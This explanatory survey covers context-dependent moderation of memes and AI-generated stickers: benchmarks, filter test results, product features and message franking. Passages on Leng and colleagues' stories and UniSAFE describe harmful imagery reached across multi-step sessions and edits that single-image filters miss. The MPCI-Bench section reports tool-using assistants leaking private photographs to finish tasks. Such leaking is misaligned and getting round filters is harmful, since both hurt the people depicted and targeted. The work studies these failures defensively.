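A vision-language model can take the meme, the post and the comments in one prompt, so it needs no special network for the thread. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 1,565 memes from five Reddit communities, each with its post and, if there was a suitable one, the top comment. Two of the communities share all kinds of memes, while the others specialise in programming, British life and relationships. The community matters for a joke about "stack" and "heap", for example, because programmers use both words as technical terms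 and most other people don't.

Three annotators labelled each item, and the researchers gave ten models four tasks:

- **Post and meme:** decide whether the post explains the meme or the meme illustrates the post.
- **Comment:** decide whether the top comment supports, disputes or extends the post, and whether its writer means it literally.
- **Connections:** explain how the post, the meme and the comment fit together.
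- **Intent:** say in a sentence what the poster wanted to do, such as complain or make people laugh.

One model was the weakest on every task, and another was the strongest. The first two scores are accuracy, and the last two are ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches the annotators' answer.

| Task | LLaVA-OneVision | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Post and meme | 56.3% | 83.2% |
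| Comment | 38.9% | 71.3% |
| Connections | 22.5 | 60.4 |
| Intent | 10.9 | 44.9 |

On the first task, a language model that had only a description of the picture scored 54.8 per cent and an older image model scored 52.1 per cent, close to chance. Gemini's 83.2 per cent suggests that stronger models combine the post with the picture. The intent scores were much lower, but they were measured with ROUGE-L, which gives little credit for a correct answer in different words. On a measure that compares meaning, Gemini scored 52.3 for intent, still its lowest score on any task.

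Zhao and colleagues describe two main kinds of failure. Some models miss important information in the post or comments, and others focus on details of the picture and overlook why somebody posted it. Ignoring the context accounted for 41.7 per cent of the errors made by ordinary vision-language models and 22.5 per cent of those made by models that reason at length before answering. The reasoning models more often started with a correct interpretation and then went wrong as their answers grew longer.

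MemeReaCon tests whether a model understands the intent behind a meme, not whether it detects harm. A model could correctly say that someone posted a monkey under the footballer's photograph to be funny, and a moderator would still have to decide whether the joke was a racist insult. The benchmark also keeps each meme with its original post, so it doesn't test whether a model changes its answer when the same meme appears with a different post, as the sticker problem requires.

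### Detecting hate with the post

Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, collected 2,455 memes with their posts from 4chan, X and the Chinese platform Weibo, and labelled 1,318 of the memes as hateful. Eight models then judged whether each meme was hateful, once from the meme alone and once with the text of its post. The table gives the F1 scores.

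| Model | Meme alone | Meme and post |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 13B | 75.9 | 54.3 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 77.5 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 91.0 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 87.1 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 86.5 |
| Gemini 3 | 57.6 | 70.8 |

In Xing and colleagues' figures, the post's effect on these verdicts ranges from a fall of more than 21 points to a gain of 13. Only two of the eight models improved, so the post didn't help in general, but it made a large difference for some models. Xing and colleagues nevertheless call the effect negligible, within about 3 points either way.

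A classifier's behaviour can also change while its F1 stays the same. When GPT-4o was given the post, its recall rose from 80 to 89 per cent, but its precision fell from 94 to 84 per cent. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of the harmless memes without the post and about 20 per cent with it. Under the cost rule, a service that considered missed abuse much worse than wrong blocks might still prefer to include the post.

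When Gemini 3 was given the surrounding post, its recall rose from 42 to 60 per cent and its false-positive rate rose from about 4 to 11 per cent. Nearly all of the gain in recall came from 4chan, where it rose from 49 to 71 per cent, compared with 13 to 17 per cent on Weibo and 8 to 11 per cent on X. Hateful posts on 4chan often contain explicit slurs, so Gemini may simply have been detecting the slurs in the post. There would be no slurs to detect when someone sends a friendly-looking sticker in reply to an ordinary photograph.

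The labelling method also limits the conclusions the test can support. Three small vision-language models first labelled each meme, using the picture and the post, and people reviewed the cases on which the models disagreed. The researchers discarded memes that remained ambiguous, and three graduates voted on the rest. One of the labelling models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, then got the highest score in the test, but that score partly measures its agreement with its own labels.

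In a separate test, models had to name the kind of hate, such as racial or political, and they usually did worse when they also saw the post. But the instructions for labelling the categories mentioned only the image, so a model that noticed a second target in the post could score lower for a better answer.

This test therefore leaves it unclear whether newer models are closing the gap. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, was the newest model tested and improved the most when given the post, but it still missed 40 per cent of the hateful memes. Later models may do better. MemeReaCon gives more reason for optimism, since the stronger models it tested were much better at relating a meme to its post. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which examines vision-language models' explanations of their verdicts on memes, still finds that they tend to ignore context and irony. It also describes correct verdicts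 supported by faulty reasoning, which an accuracy score would count as successes.

The post in Xing and colleagues' test also gives only part of the context. It includes what the sender wrote beside the meme, but not the message the sender was answering or anything about the recipient. The researchers acknowledged that pictures without words can be hateful but removed them too, so their procedure would have discarded the monkey sticker before it reached any model.

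## Tests of image generators and safety filters across a conversation

A picture's meaning can also depend on earlier messages to its generator, and researchers have tested whether safety filters take those messages into account. Most of these tests use conversations between one person and a model, and few vary who sends a picture to whom.

### Hateful stories in ordinary pictures

In a Nazi children's book from 1936, one picture shows a prosperous couple consulting a thin Jewish lawyer. In a later picture, the couple are poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Either picture alone could pass as an ordinary scene, but together they imply that the lawyer ruined his clients. Leng and colleagues, who give this example, tested whether image generators would produce new stories of this kind and whether filters would detect them.

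The researchers used 55 stories adapted from posts on 4chan. Fifty were hateful towards a social group, and five were dark distortions of children's stories. Each story took two to five pictures. The researchers made 330 versions by combining each story with two languages (English and Chinese) and three visual styles. They ran each version three times on each of five generators from Google and OpenAI, for a total of 4,950 sessions.

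The generators seldom refused. Depending on the generator, 2.2 to 6.2 per cent of sessions did not produce all the pictures, and some of those failures may have been technical. Human annotators judged whether each of the 4,717 finished series conveyed a hateful story. More than 80 per cent did for every generator, and 99.0 per cent did for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. If failed sessions are included, the share falls to about 93 per cent for GPT Image 2 and about 79 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Image, the lowest of the generators.

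Gemini 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 scored 97 and 99 per cent in English but 64 and 66 per cent in Chinese. The Chinese scores were lower because the generators often garbled Chinese words that the story needed on a sign or in a speech bubble, not because of better safeguards. The newer generators could write Chinese, so they could also finish the stories.

Weak models can look safe for the same reason in *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 6,802 cases using different routes to the same harmful result. GPT-5 produced an unsafe picture in 26.4 per cent of cases after a single request, 31.3 per cent after a series of edits, and 34.8 per cent when asked to combine several pictures. Gemini 2.5 was also less safe over a series of edits. But all eight open models that could do both tasks produced fewer unsafe pictures over a series of edits than from a single request,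 and OmniGen2's rate fell from 55.8 to 17.4 per cent. The most likely explanation is that these models were worse at following several steps.

An image-only filter has a chance of catching the harm in Lee and colleagues' test because the last picture shows it, whereas no single picture in the stories does.

### What reading the prompts adds

To test filters, Leng and colleagues collected 969 hateful series of pictures and made 990 harmless counterparts with similar characters and settings, so a filter could not succeed just by flagging everything that showed a particular group of people. Some filters received the pictures joined into one image, and others received them separately and in order.

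| Check | What it saw | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Separate pictures | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Joined pictures | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q16 | Joined pictures | 34.9% | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Joined pictures | 51.5% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct verdict | Separate pictures | 67.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, description first | Joined pictures | 80.2% | 0.3% |
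| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, monitoring | First picture and all prompts so far | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, monitoring | All prompts so far | 97.3% | 1.8% |

The first three are dedicated safety tools, and none caught more than about a third of the stories. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite are general vision-language models. In the last two rows, Gemini monitored the session as it went on and could stop it before the story was complete.

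The monitor that read only prompts caught 17 percentage points more than the best check on finished pictures. Both used the same model, so model quality doesn't explain the difference, but they were tested on different material. The prompt-only monitor judged 110 hateful and 110 harmless sequences of prompts, while the other checks judged the 1,959 series of pictures. The monitor that also received the first picture allows a fairer comparison because it was tested on those same series. It beat the best picture check by about 12 points.

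Those 12 points are an estimate of how much a filter gains from seeing the prompts behind a series of images. The prompts describe what the user wanted, so the filter doesn't have to work out from the images alone which details matter. Part of the gain may come from legibility, since a filter can read the words in a speech bubble more easily as text than in an image.

Missing context accounts for only some of the failures, though. Gemini caught 66.7 per cent of the hateful series when it gave a direct verdict on the joined pictures, and 80.2 per cent when it described the story before judging it, although it had no new information. The monitor with the first picture was 26 points better than the direct verdict, and describing the story first closed about half of that gap.

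The false-positive rate of 1.8 per cent is uncertain because it is based on only two false alarms in 110 harmless sequences. The true rate could plausibly be well under 1 per cent or as high as 6 per cent. If one session in 1,000 were hateful, a rate of 1.8 per cent would mean about 18 wrongly ended sessions for each hateful one. Ordinary sessions would probably cause fewer false alarms, because the harmless sequences in the test were deliberately made similar to hateful ones.

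A service where the user later posts the pictures can't use such a monitor, because it doesn't have the prompts. It may have the post, the recipient and the earlier messages, but Leng and colleagues didn't test whether these could make up for the missing prompts.

### Pictures that are harmful together

The monkey under the footballer's photograph is also a combination of two pictures that would each look harmless alone. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 1,434 such combinations in seven categories, including hate, violence and self-harm. One example combines pictures of scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. The researchers added the same number of harmless sets and kept 287 harmful and 287 harmless sets for testing.

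Four commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, caught between 10 and 30 per cent of the harmful sets. The services were designed for single images, so the researchers joined the pictures in each set into one image. Joining pictures can cause mistakes. GPT-5.4 caught 75.6 per cent of the harmful sets when it received the pictures separately but 58.5 per cent when they were joined, and joining also led it to flag more of the harmless sets.

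Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest recall, 94.1 per cent, but wrongly flagged about 33 per cent of the harmless sets. GPT-5.4, with separate pictures, wrongly flagged about 6 per cent. Which is better depends on how bad a missed harmful set is compared with a wrong block. In the earlier invented example, 30 of 1,000 uses are insults and a missed insult is as bad as 20 wrong blocks. If these error rates carried over to stickers, Claude's errors would be as bad as about 353 wrong blocks and GPT-5.4's as bad as about 207, compared with 600 for allowing everything.

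MiShield, which Lv and colleagues based on a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters, did better than either. They trained it to name the important objects in the pictures, explain how those objects were connected, then give a verdict. It caught 92.0 per cent of the harmful sets and wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of the harmless ones, for a total cost of about 143 in the same example. However, it had trained on sets from the same collection, so its lead might shrink on pictures from elsewhere.

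The large models may also have had an advantage, because GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped label the collection. When all three agreed about a set, their verdict became its label, and people decided the rest. A mistake that all three made would therefore count as a correct answer.

These results suggest that a service could catch more abuse by checking a sticker together with the picture it was sent in reply to. Some cases would still be undecided, because a racist and a fan condemning racism can both put the monkey beside the footballer's photograph. A filter would need the text of their posts to tell them apart.

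### Dialogues that change what a question means

*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use such words. It covers users' questions to an AI assistant about a picture, and it keeps the picture fixed while changing the user's purpose. It has 752 original pictures and three edited variants of each. Its 30,080 test items consist of 12,032 dialogues and 18,048 questions about the user's intent. Half of the material replaces the picture with a written description, and the main scores combine both halves.

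Each dialogue has three messages from the user, and each harmful dialogue has a harmless partner that differs in one message. One picture shows hikers near the edge of a cliff. There are two ways in which the purpose can change:

- **Escalation:** The first two messages are the same in both dialogues. In the last message, the user asks either which part of the rock might give way or what safety equipment the hikers need.
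- **Context switch:** The last two messages stay nearly the same, but the first one differs. In one dialogue the user says at the start that they want to hurt somebody, and in the other they ask about safety precautions.

The second kind is closer to the sticker problem. The meaning of a question about loose rock depends on whether it follows a threat or a question about safety, much as the monkey's meaning depends on the message it answers.

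Fifteen models had to choose the user's real intent from four options. The options included both the harmful and the harmless purpose, so a model that always chose the harmless one would do well on harmless dialogues and badly on harmful ones. LLaVA 1.6, a small open model, came close to this in the escalating dialogues, where it identified 81 per cent of the harmless purposes but only 25 per cent of the harmful ones, no better than guessing.

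| Model | Escalation: harmless | Escalation: harmful | Context switch: harmless | Context switch: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 81.3% | 24.6% | 84.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.4% | 62.7% | 86.1% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.5% | 74.8% | 86.8% | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.3% | 82.7% | 73.0% | 96.0% |

The models recognised harmful purposes more often when the user stated them at the start. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most likely of the four models in the table to judge a purpose harmful. It missed few harmful purposes but misjudged about a quarter of the harmless ones.

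A model can recognise the purpose of a dialogue and still give an unsuitable answer. GPT-5-mini also graded the models' answers from 1 to 5, for caution in harmful dialogues and for helpfulness in harmless ones. In the context-switch dialogues, GPT-4.1 identified 88 per cent of the harmful purposes but scored only 2.85 for caution, while GPT-5.2 scored 4.50.

Liu and colleagues then added five existing defences to an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. One of them, a protective instruction called DPP, raised the model's caution score in the context-switch dialogues from 2.87 to 4.05 and made the model slightly more helpful. But the share of harmful purposes the model identified fell from 76 to 54 per cent, a drop that a safety score alone would not show.

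### Changing the picture and the request separately

Comparing two dialogues about the same picture shows whether the words affect a verdict, but not whether the model combines the words with the picture, because it might reach the right verdict from the words alone. To address this, *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of two pictures with each of two requests, making a group of four cases called a quartet.

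Their example uses two close-ups of a lifting sling, only one of which shows damage. The user wants either to lift a load with the sling or to use it in a lesson without a load. The table shows whether each combination of picture and request creates a risk.

| | Lift a load | Lesson without a load |
|---|---|---|
| Damage visible | Risk | No risk |
| No damage visible | No risk | No risk |

If f is 1 for a risk and 0 for no risk, with the first number giving the row and the second the column, the effect of combining the two is

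interaction = (f₁₁ − f₁₂) − (f₂₁ − f₂₂)

For the sling this is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. An image-only filter gives the same verdict on both cases in a row, so both brackets are zero and the result is zero. A request-only filter gives the same verdict on both cases in a column, so the two brackets are equal and the result is again zero. Neither filter can get all four cases right when the true interaction isn't zero, however well it recognises damaged slings or dangerous requests.

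The test collection, JudiBench, has 60 quartets with an interaction and 60 without one. Without the second group, a model could learn to expect an interaction everywhere. In both groups, the model can answer "risk", "no risk" or "uncertain" for each case.

He and colleagues tested two small general models, Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B, and their own system, JudiAct, which is the 4B model with further training. On the 60 quartets with an interaction, which require both inputs, the two general models never got all four answers right. JudiAct got all four right on 19 quartets, or 32 per cent. Random guessing among the three possible answers would be expected to do so on fewer than one.

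The paper also reports that JudiAct's answers produced the correct interaction in 72 of the 120 quartets, or 60 per cent. But half of the quartets have an interaction of zero, so a filter that always answered "no risk" would score 50 per cent, which makes the stricter count of fully correct quartets more informative.

JudiAct had also trained on 288 other quartets, and the comparison included none of the strongest current models. The comparison therefore shows that training on such cases helps a small model, but not how well the best available filter would perform.

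The same design would work for stickers. Researchers could pair a monkey sticker and a birthday cake sticker with each of two earlier messages: a photograph of the Black footballer missing a penalty, and the question "What was your favourite animal today?" Only the monkey sent in reply to the photograph would be a racist insult. A filter would fail the test if it flagged every monkey or every reply to the photograph.

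JudiAct can also respond in more ways than most filters. It can allow a request, answer with a warning, ask for more information or refuse. Asking is the right choice when the safety of helping depends on a missing fact, and JudiAct's F1 score for this choice was 61, compared with 27 for the model it was built from. Asking may be the only justified response to a monkey sticker with no conversation around it.

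### Who receives the picture

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varies the person using the model, which none of the tests so far does. It has 5,181 scenarios built from 584 real photographs, and each scenario includes a question and a hidden profile of the user. For example, a user might show the model a piece of baklava and ask about having it for lunch. Recommending it is reasonable for most people but dangerous for someone with a nut allergy.

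Eight models answered directly 86 to 99 per cent of the time instead of asking for more information. Without the profile, none scored above 2.6 out of 5 for safety in any of the 12 subject areas, but scores rose substantially with it.

The test's design caused some of that rise. One of the five parts of the safety score measured how well the answer suited the individual, and a model can't tailor advice without information about the person. The researchers also chose profiles that made ordinary advice risky. The results show that models rarely detect missing information, but not how often that information would matter in everyday use.

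Sun and colleagues also found that the mood of a picture affected the safety of the answers more than the mood of the words. A cheerful picture could make a model less responsive to signs of danger in the question. The researchers swapped parts of the internal calculations of two small models and traced this effect to an early stage, when information from the picture enters the model's representation of the text. If moderation models behave the same way, a picture of a grinning monkey could make them less likely to detect cruel words around it. However, the study measured the quality of advice, not the detection of abuse.

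As a remedy, the researchers trained a small program called PRISM to predict which questions need more information, without giving it the profile. Given one question that needed more information and one that didn't, PRISM ranked them correctly 97.8 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 76 to 82 per cent for vision-language models on the same task. A messaging service could use such a program, like the earlier predictor for text comments, to decide when to read a conversation, but only after training it on chats.

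The recipient's culture can matter as well. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,709 descriptions of scenes that look ordinary in most places but are offensive in one of six world regions. A language model rated the harm in each from 0 to 10, once in the role of an anthropologist from the relevant region and once with no role. The ratings without a role were 0.82 points lower on average, while the two sets of ratings were similar for scenes that are harmful everywhere. The gap measures how much the role changed the model's ratings, not how much people in the regions disagree. A region is also a crude description of a recipient, because the same image may harm one person and not another who lives nearby.

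Wang and Zhang's MPCI-Bench, a test of contextual integrity, comes closest to the sticker problem because it keeps a photograph fixed and changes who sends and receives it. It has 1,026 pairs of these cases. For example, a festival photographer might appropriately send a picture of someone in traditional dress to a cultural archivist, but not to an employer screening job applicants.

The models first had to judge whether sharing the picture was appropriate. GPT-5 was right 97 per cent of the time when it saw a brief outline of the situation and 94 per cent when it read a six-sentence story. The outlines may have been too easy. In the festival example, the outline of the inappropriate version almost gives the answer by including the phrase "without subject awareness or consent".

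The models then acted as assistants with tools such as email, and did much worse. GPT-5 revealed the picture or its contents in 57 per cent of the cases where it should have kept them private, and GPT-4o did so in 90 per cent. In every story, the sender had a practical reason to share the picture, and the models often put finishing the task ahead of privacy.

An instruction to check privacy norms before acting reduced Mistral Large 3's leak rate from 82 to 30 per cent, and the model still sent 92 per cent of the pictures it should have sent, down from 97 per cent. Telling it to reason step by step reduced the leak rate to 9 per cent, but it then sent only 13 per cent of the pictures it should have sent.

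For moderation, the judgements matter more than the leaks, because a filter only has to assess a message, not complete the sender's task. The judgements suggest that a model can apply facts about a sender and a recipient when given them. But the harm in MPCI-Bench is a loss of privacy, and an insult may be harder to judge. The stories also name everyone involved and explain their roles, information a messaging app would seldom find in a chat.

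## Image generators inside messaging apps and what their filters can see

In a product, unlike in a test, the information a filter receives depends on whether the image generator is part of the messaging app, part of the phone's keyboard, or a separate app that exports pictures to a chat.

### Where the generator sits

During October 2023, Meta gradually gave selected users of Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram a built-in tool that turned typed descriptions into stickers. Hyperallergic's *Meta's AI Sticker Generator Proves We Can't Be Trusted* lists some of the prompts Meta suggested, such as "a raccoon on a motorbike". WhatsApp still offered stickers made by Meta AI in August 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *You may soon be able to create and export custom WhatsApp stickers*. Because Meta runs both the generator and the messaging apps, it is better placed than most companies to check generated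 images against the conversation, at least where it can read the chat.

Apple put its image generators on the phone itself. Axios' *Apple Intelligence's images* reviews a 2024 test version of two of them: Genmoji, which makes a new emoji from a description wherever the keyboard appears, and Image Playground, which makes larger pictures. Image Playground offered only a cartoon style and a professional illustration style, so nobody could use it to make a convincing fake photograph. Most pictures showed only a face, which left less room for anything offensive. Apple loosened the style limit in 2025 by adding ChatGPT's styles to Image Playground in iOS 26, as PhoneArena describes.

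Those limits deal with harm visible in the picture. But Apple also let users make pictures of people in their photo libraries, including children, which other companies had blocked. A cartoon of a classmate in a party hat is friendly if sent to her on her birthday, but bullying if sent to a group chat where people have spent the week mocking her for not being invited to a party.

Users make OpenAI's stickers in ChatGPT, which is separate from the apps where they send them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) dates the feature to 31 August 2026 and lists it as available to everyone who uses ChatGPT on a phone. According to Mendes's *ChatGPT now lets users create custom iMessage and WhatsApp stickers*, the user uploads a photograph or describes an idea, then exports the result to iMessage, WhatsApp (which requires at least three stickers) or the phone's photo collection. In iMessage,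 the stickers get their own section beside the user's other stickers. OpenAI can therefore check a sticker when the user makes it, but the user can then send it in any number of chats.

OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Mendes, suggests turning an "inside joke" into stickers, and outsiders by definition don't get an inside joke. In TechRadar's *I thought ChatGPT’s new Stickers feature sounded like peak AI slop*, the reviewer made a set from a photograph of a pet chihuahua and found that the dog's face "works great as a reaction to anything". That versatility also makes stickers hard to moderate.

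Another OpenAI feature, a plugin for ChatGPT's desktop app on newer Macs, does have access to the chat. Since 20 August 2026, it has been able to read and search the user's Apple Messages conversations and send messages. By default, ChatGPT asks the user to approve the message and its recipients first. An assistant with this access could identify who a sticker is for and which message it replies to. But the plugin is a convenience for the sender, and a harasser can leave it off.

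### What people found in Meta's stickers

The Verge's *Facebook’s new AI-generated stickers are lewd, rude, and occasionally nude* (2023) describes stickers that users shared within days of the launch, including child soldiers, Nintendo characters with guns, and nude drawings of Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister. According to The Decoder's *The Internet is already having "fun" with Meta's generative AI stickers*, Meta's researchers had warned in their paper on Emu, the model behind the stickers, that it could still produce biased or offensive pictures after "multiple hours" of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

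Anyone would recognise most of these stickers as bad output. A filter that processes only the picture can check for nudity or a child holding a rifle.

In *Meta faces allegations of racism against Palestinians over WhatsApp's AI sticker generator*, Bhuiyan (2023) reported for the Guardian that the generator produced images of a gun, or a boy with a gun, for the prompts "Palestinian", "Palestine" and "Muslim boy Palestinian". The prompt "Israeli boy" produced cartoons of children reading and playing football. Results varied between users, but the Guardian confirmed the gun images with screenshots and its own tests.

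A ban on armed children would have caught some of these stickers from the picture alone. But a sticker of a gun is unremarkable if the user asked for a gun, and insulting if the user typed "Palestine". A filter needs the prompt, but not the chat, to tell these cases apart. The user who typed the prompt, who may be Palestinian, sees the insult before sending anything. The contrast with the Israeli boy is even harder to catch, because it only appears when somebody compares the results of several prompts.

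OECD's *WhatsApp AI Sticker Generator Produces Biased, Harmful Images for Palestinian Prompts* (2023), an entry in a public log of AI incidents, treats the harm as real rather than potential because the pictures already existed and people had criticised them. It also includes a headline in which Meta promises to "continue to improve these features".

These reports show that the failures were possible, but not how common they were, because people publish the prompts that produce shocking images and leave out those that produce ordinary ones. Even a very low failure rate can produce enough bad images for many news stories. OpenAI's users make 4 billion images each week, so if one in a million were bad, there would be 4,000 a week.

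The press is also unlikely to find harm that depends on the chat, because an image such as a grinning cartoon monkey looks harmless on its own. The lack of news stories about such stickers is therefore no evidence that they rarely hurt anyone.

### What OpenAI's filters receive

OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 describes checks on the prompt, on any uploaded pictures, and on the finished image before the user sees it. All of this material comes from the user's exchange with ChatGPT, which doesn't include the chat where the sticker will end up.

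OpenAI tested these checks with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. In the hate category, one of the two Images 2.5 models produced a safe picture in 87.7 per cent of attempts, the checks blocked 11.9 per cent, and the user saw a forbidden picture in 0.36 per cent. The checks therefore stopped about 97 per cent of the attempts that didn't produce a safe picture. But "safe" means only that the picture broke none of OpenAI's rules. If a tester had typed "happy monkey" while planning to insult a footballer with the picture, it would have counted as safe.

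The three outcomes also leave out harmless requests that the checks refuse. OpenAI (2025) measured both unsafe output and wrong refusals in the system card for an earlier generator. With checks on only the prompt and the picture, the system avoided unsafe output in 95.5 per cent of cases and avoided wrong refusals in 94.1 per cent. When the chat model could also refuse requests, the system avoided unsafe output more often (97.1 per cent) but avoided wrong refusals less often (85.6 per cent).

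If both figures are shares of the same set of requests, the extra refusals prevented 16 unsafe pictures per 1,000 requests and caused 85 wrong refusals, or about five for each unsafe picture prevented. A company that considers an unsafe picture 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal would accept that ratio. But the requests came from testers who were trying to defeat the system. Most ordinary requests are harmless, so ordinary use would probably produce many more wrong refusals for each unsafe picture prevented.

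OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a separate, free checking service for developers who build their own sticker apps. The developer sends text, a picture or both, and the service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm. Only six categories accept pictures, and they cover sexual content, violence and self-harm. Hate and harassment are "text only", so a picture without text scores 0 for both. The monkey sticker would therefore get a hate score of 0 even if the developer knew it was being sent to a Black footballer. This probably helps explain why the service caught only 7 per cent of the hateful picture stories in Leng and colleagues' test.

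Adding the chat as text wouldn't solve the problem. If the footballer had written "Gutted about the penalty" under his photograph, neither those words nor the monkey would raise the hate score. The text checks can also flag harmless text. OpenAI warns developers that a response can trigger a flag just because it discusses harmful content, even if it is a refusal. A fan's post condemning monkey insults could trigger one too.

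A developer doesn't have to rely on these scores, which OpenAI describes as signals, not automatic decisions. A general vision-language model can take both the sticker and the chat as input, if the developer has access to the chat.

### What wrong blocks cost users

In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied how people experience the filters on AI tools. They read the policies of 14 tools that generate text or images. They then collected 1,123 Reddit posts about six of the tools and analysed a random sample of 130, along with 3,839 comments.

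Users described many correct blocks, and some were grateful for them. But they also reported that five of the six tools blocked harmless requests. One user couldn't ask for a "headshot", meaning a portrait, apparently because the word can also mean a shot to the head. Another had one of four pencil sketches of foxes blocked, and when the user asked why, ChatGPT said it didn't know.

Users of each of the six tools also complained that the filters ignored the context of their work. In this study, "context" means the purpose of the request, such as a horror story or a medieval battle, not the recipient of the picture. The complaint is still related to the sticker problem, because in both cases the filter applies one rule to a picture that people use for different purposes.

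The study suggests that a wrong block can do more harm than the loss of one picture. One user wrote of getting so many warnings "for nothing" that they became afraid to try new ideas and stopped using the tool. Another waited five months to get an account back. The earlier calculation should therefore count the harmless pictures that people never ask for because a previous block put them off as part of the harm of a wrong block, which raises the threshold for blocking.

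Users have few ways to correct these mistakes. Only five of the 14 tools clearly described an appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals were for restricted accounts, not blocked pictures. The image tool DreamStudio advised users to try a different prompt. Explanations were often generic, though some error messages for developers now give more detail. In *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum about wrong blocks, the error message shows that the check on the finished picture stopped the request and that the category was "sexual".

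The Chicago study can't show how often wrong blocks happen. The researchers searched for words such as "censor" and "ban", which people tend to use when they are annoyed, and they counted a tool as having a problem even if few users mentioned it. The posts also date from October 2024 or earlier, so they describe older filters.

App reviews are similarly mixed. In *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025), 55 per cent of the reviews that discussed content policies expressed dissatisfaction and 28 per cent were positive. Only 6 per cent were complaints that the filters let bad content through.

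That last figure is a poor measure of how much abuse gets through, because reviews come from an image generator's users, and the people its pictures hurt may never have opened it. The footballer, for example, has no reason to review the app that made the monkey picture. Evidence from users is therefore much better for finding wrongly blocked requests than for finding insults the filter missed.

### What encryption hides and what a phone can see

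If a company's servers generate a sticker, they must receive the prompt, even if the user opened the sticker tool from an end-to-end encrypted chat. The company that delivers the messages can normally also see which accounts are writing to each other and when. A company that runs both services could know that someone asked for a happy monkey and sent a message to a footballer a minute later, but not that the message contained the monkey.

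A check running on the phone could read the chat, including earlier messages still stored there. If the two brothers have used the family nickname in any of those messages, the check could find it.

Phones can now run models that read both text and pictures. Apple (2025) describes one with about 3 billion parameters, the numbers learned in training. Apple stores most of them in 2 bits each, so they take up roughly 0.75 gigabytes. Other companies' apps can use the model. Apple recommends it for jobs such as summarising and understanding text, and advises against using it as a source of general knowledge.

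That is a drawback for moderation, which requires knowing that racists liken Black people to monkeys. Small models may also make poor use of the chat. In Xing and colleagues' meme test, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a model of about the same size, detected hate less well when it also received the post. A determined harasser can also evade a check on the sender's phone by using a modified app without it. A check on the recipient's phone avoids this problem.

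A phone can check a chat and hide a suspicious sticker behind a warning without revealing anything to the company. If it also reports the sticker, someone outside the chat learns what was in it, which encryption is supposed to prevent. At the error rates of the context-aware check in the earlier invented example, reporting every flag would reveal about 19 innocent exchanges to the company for every 27 insults.

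### How a report can prove what somebody sent

A report from the recipient doesn't break encryption in this way because, as *Outside Looking In* (2022) explains, the recipient has chosen to show the message to the company. But the company never saw the original message, so it has to trust the report. A user could invent a racist message and blame it on somebody else.

Message franking, which Facebook introduced for its encrypted chats, solves this problem. It depends on a commitment, a short code that reveals nothing about its message and can't later be matched to a different one.

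1. The sender's phone encrypts the sticker along with a key for checking the commitment. It attaches the commitment where the server can see it.
2. The server uses a secret key of its own to calculate a tag from the commitment, and sends the tag on with the message.
3. The recipient's phone decrypts the message and checks that it matches the commitment. If it doesn't, the phone rejects the message.
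4. If the recipient reports the sticker, the phone sends the company the sticker, its key, the commitment and the tag. The company checks that the tag is genuine and that the sticker matches the commitment.

The third step prevents a harasser from sending something the recipient can see but can't report, and the fourth prevents a recipient from inventing a message. Franking can also protect someone who reports an illegal picture, because it proves that they received the picture and didn't send it.

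*SoK* (2022), a survey of these systems, describes an attack on Facebook's original design that made reports of abusive attachments fail, which is especially relevant to stickers. The survey also criticises designs in which reporting one message reveals the whole session, and favours letting the recipient choose what to disclose. In ordinary encrypted chats, senders can plausibly deny having written a message. According to *SoK* (2023), franking removes that protection against the moderator, but not against outsiders who lack the moderator's key.

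Proof that somebody sent a monkey doesn't show which message the monkey was answering. Namavari and Ristenpart (2025) extend the method to whole conversations in *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*. They point out that a user can mislead a moderator by reporting genuine messages but leaving some out. Suppose a footballer writes to a friend, "What was your favourite animal today?" and then, "I've been dropped from the team." The friend answers the question with the monkey sticker. If the footballer reports only the second message and the sticker, the friend seems to be mocking him.

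Exact times wouldn't show whether the friend had received the second message before sending the monkey, because that message may still have been on its way. The company also can't rely on the friend's phone to report which messages it had received, since a harasser's phone could send a false report. In Namavari and Ristenpart's design, the server keeps separate counts of the messages each person has sent and received, and includes the current counts in each tag.

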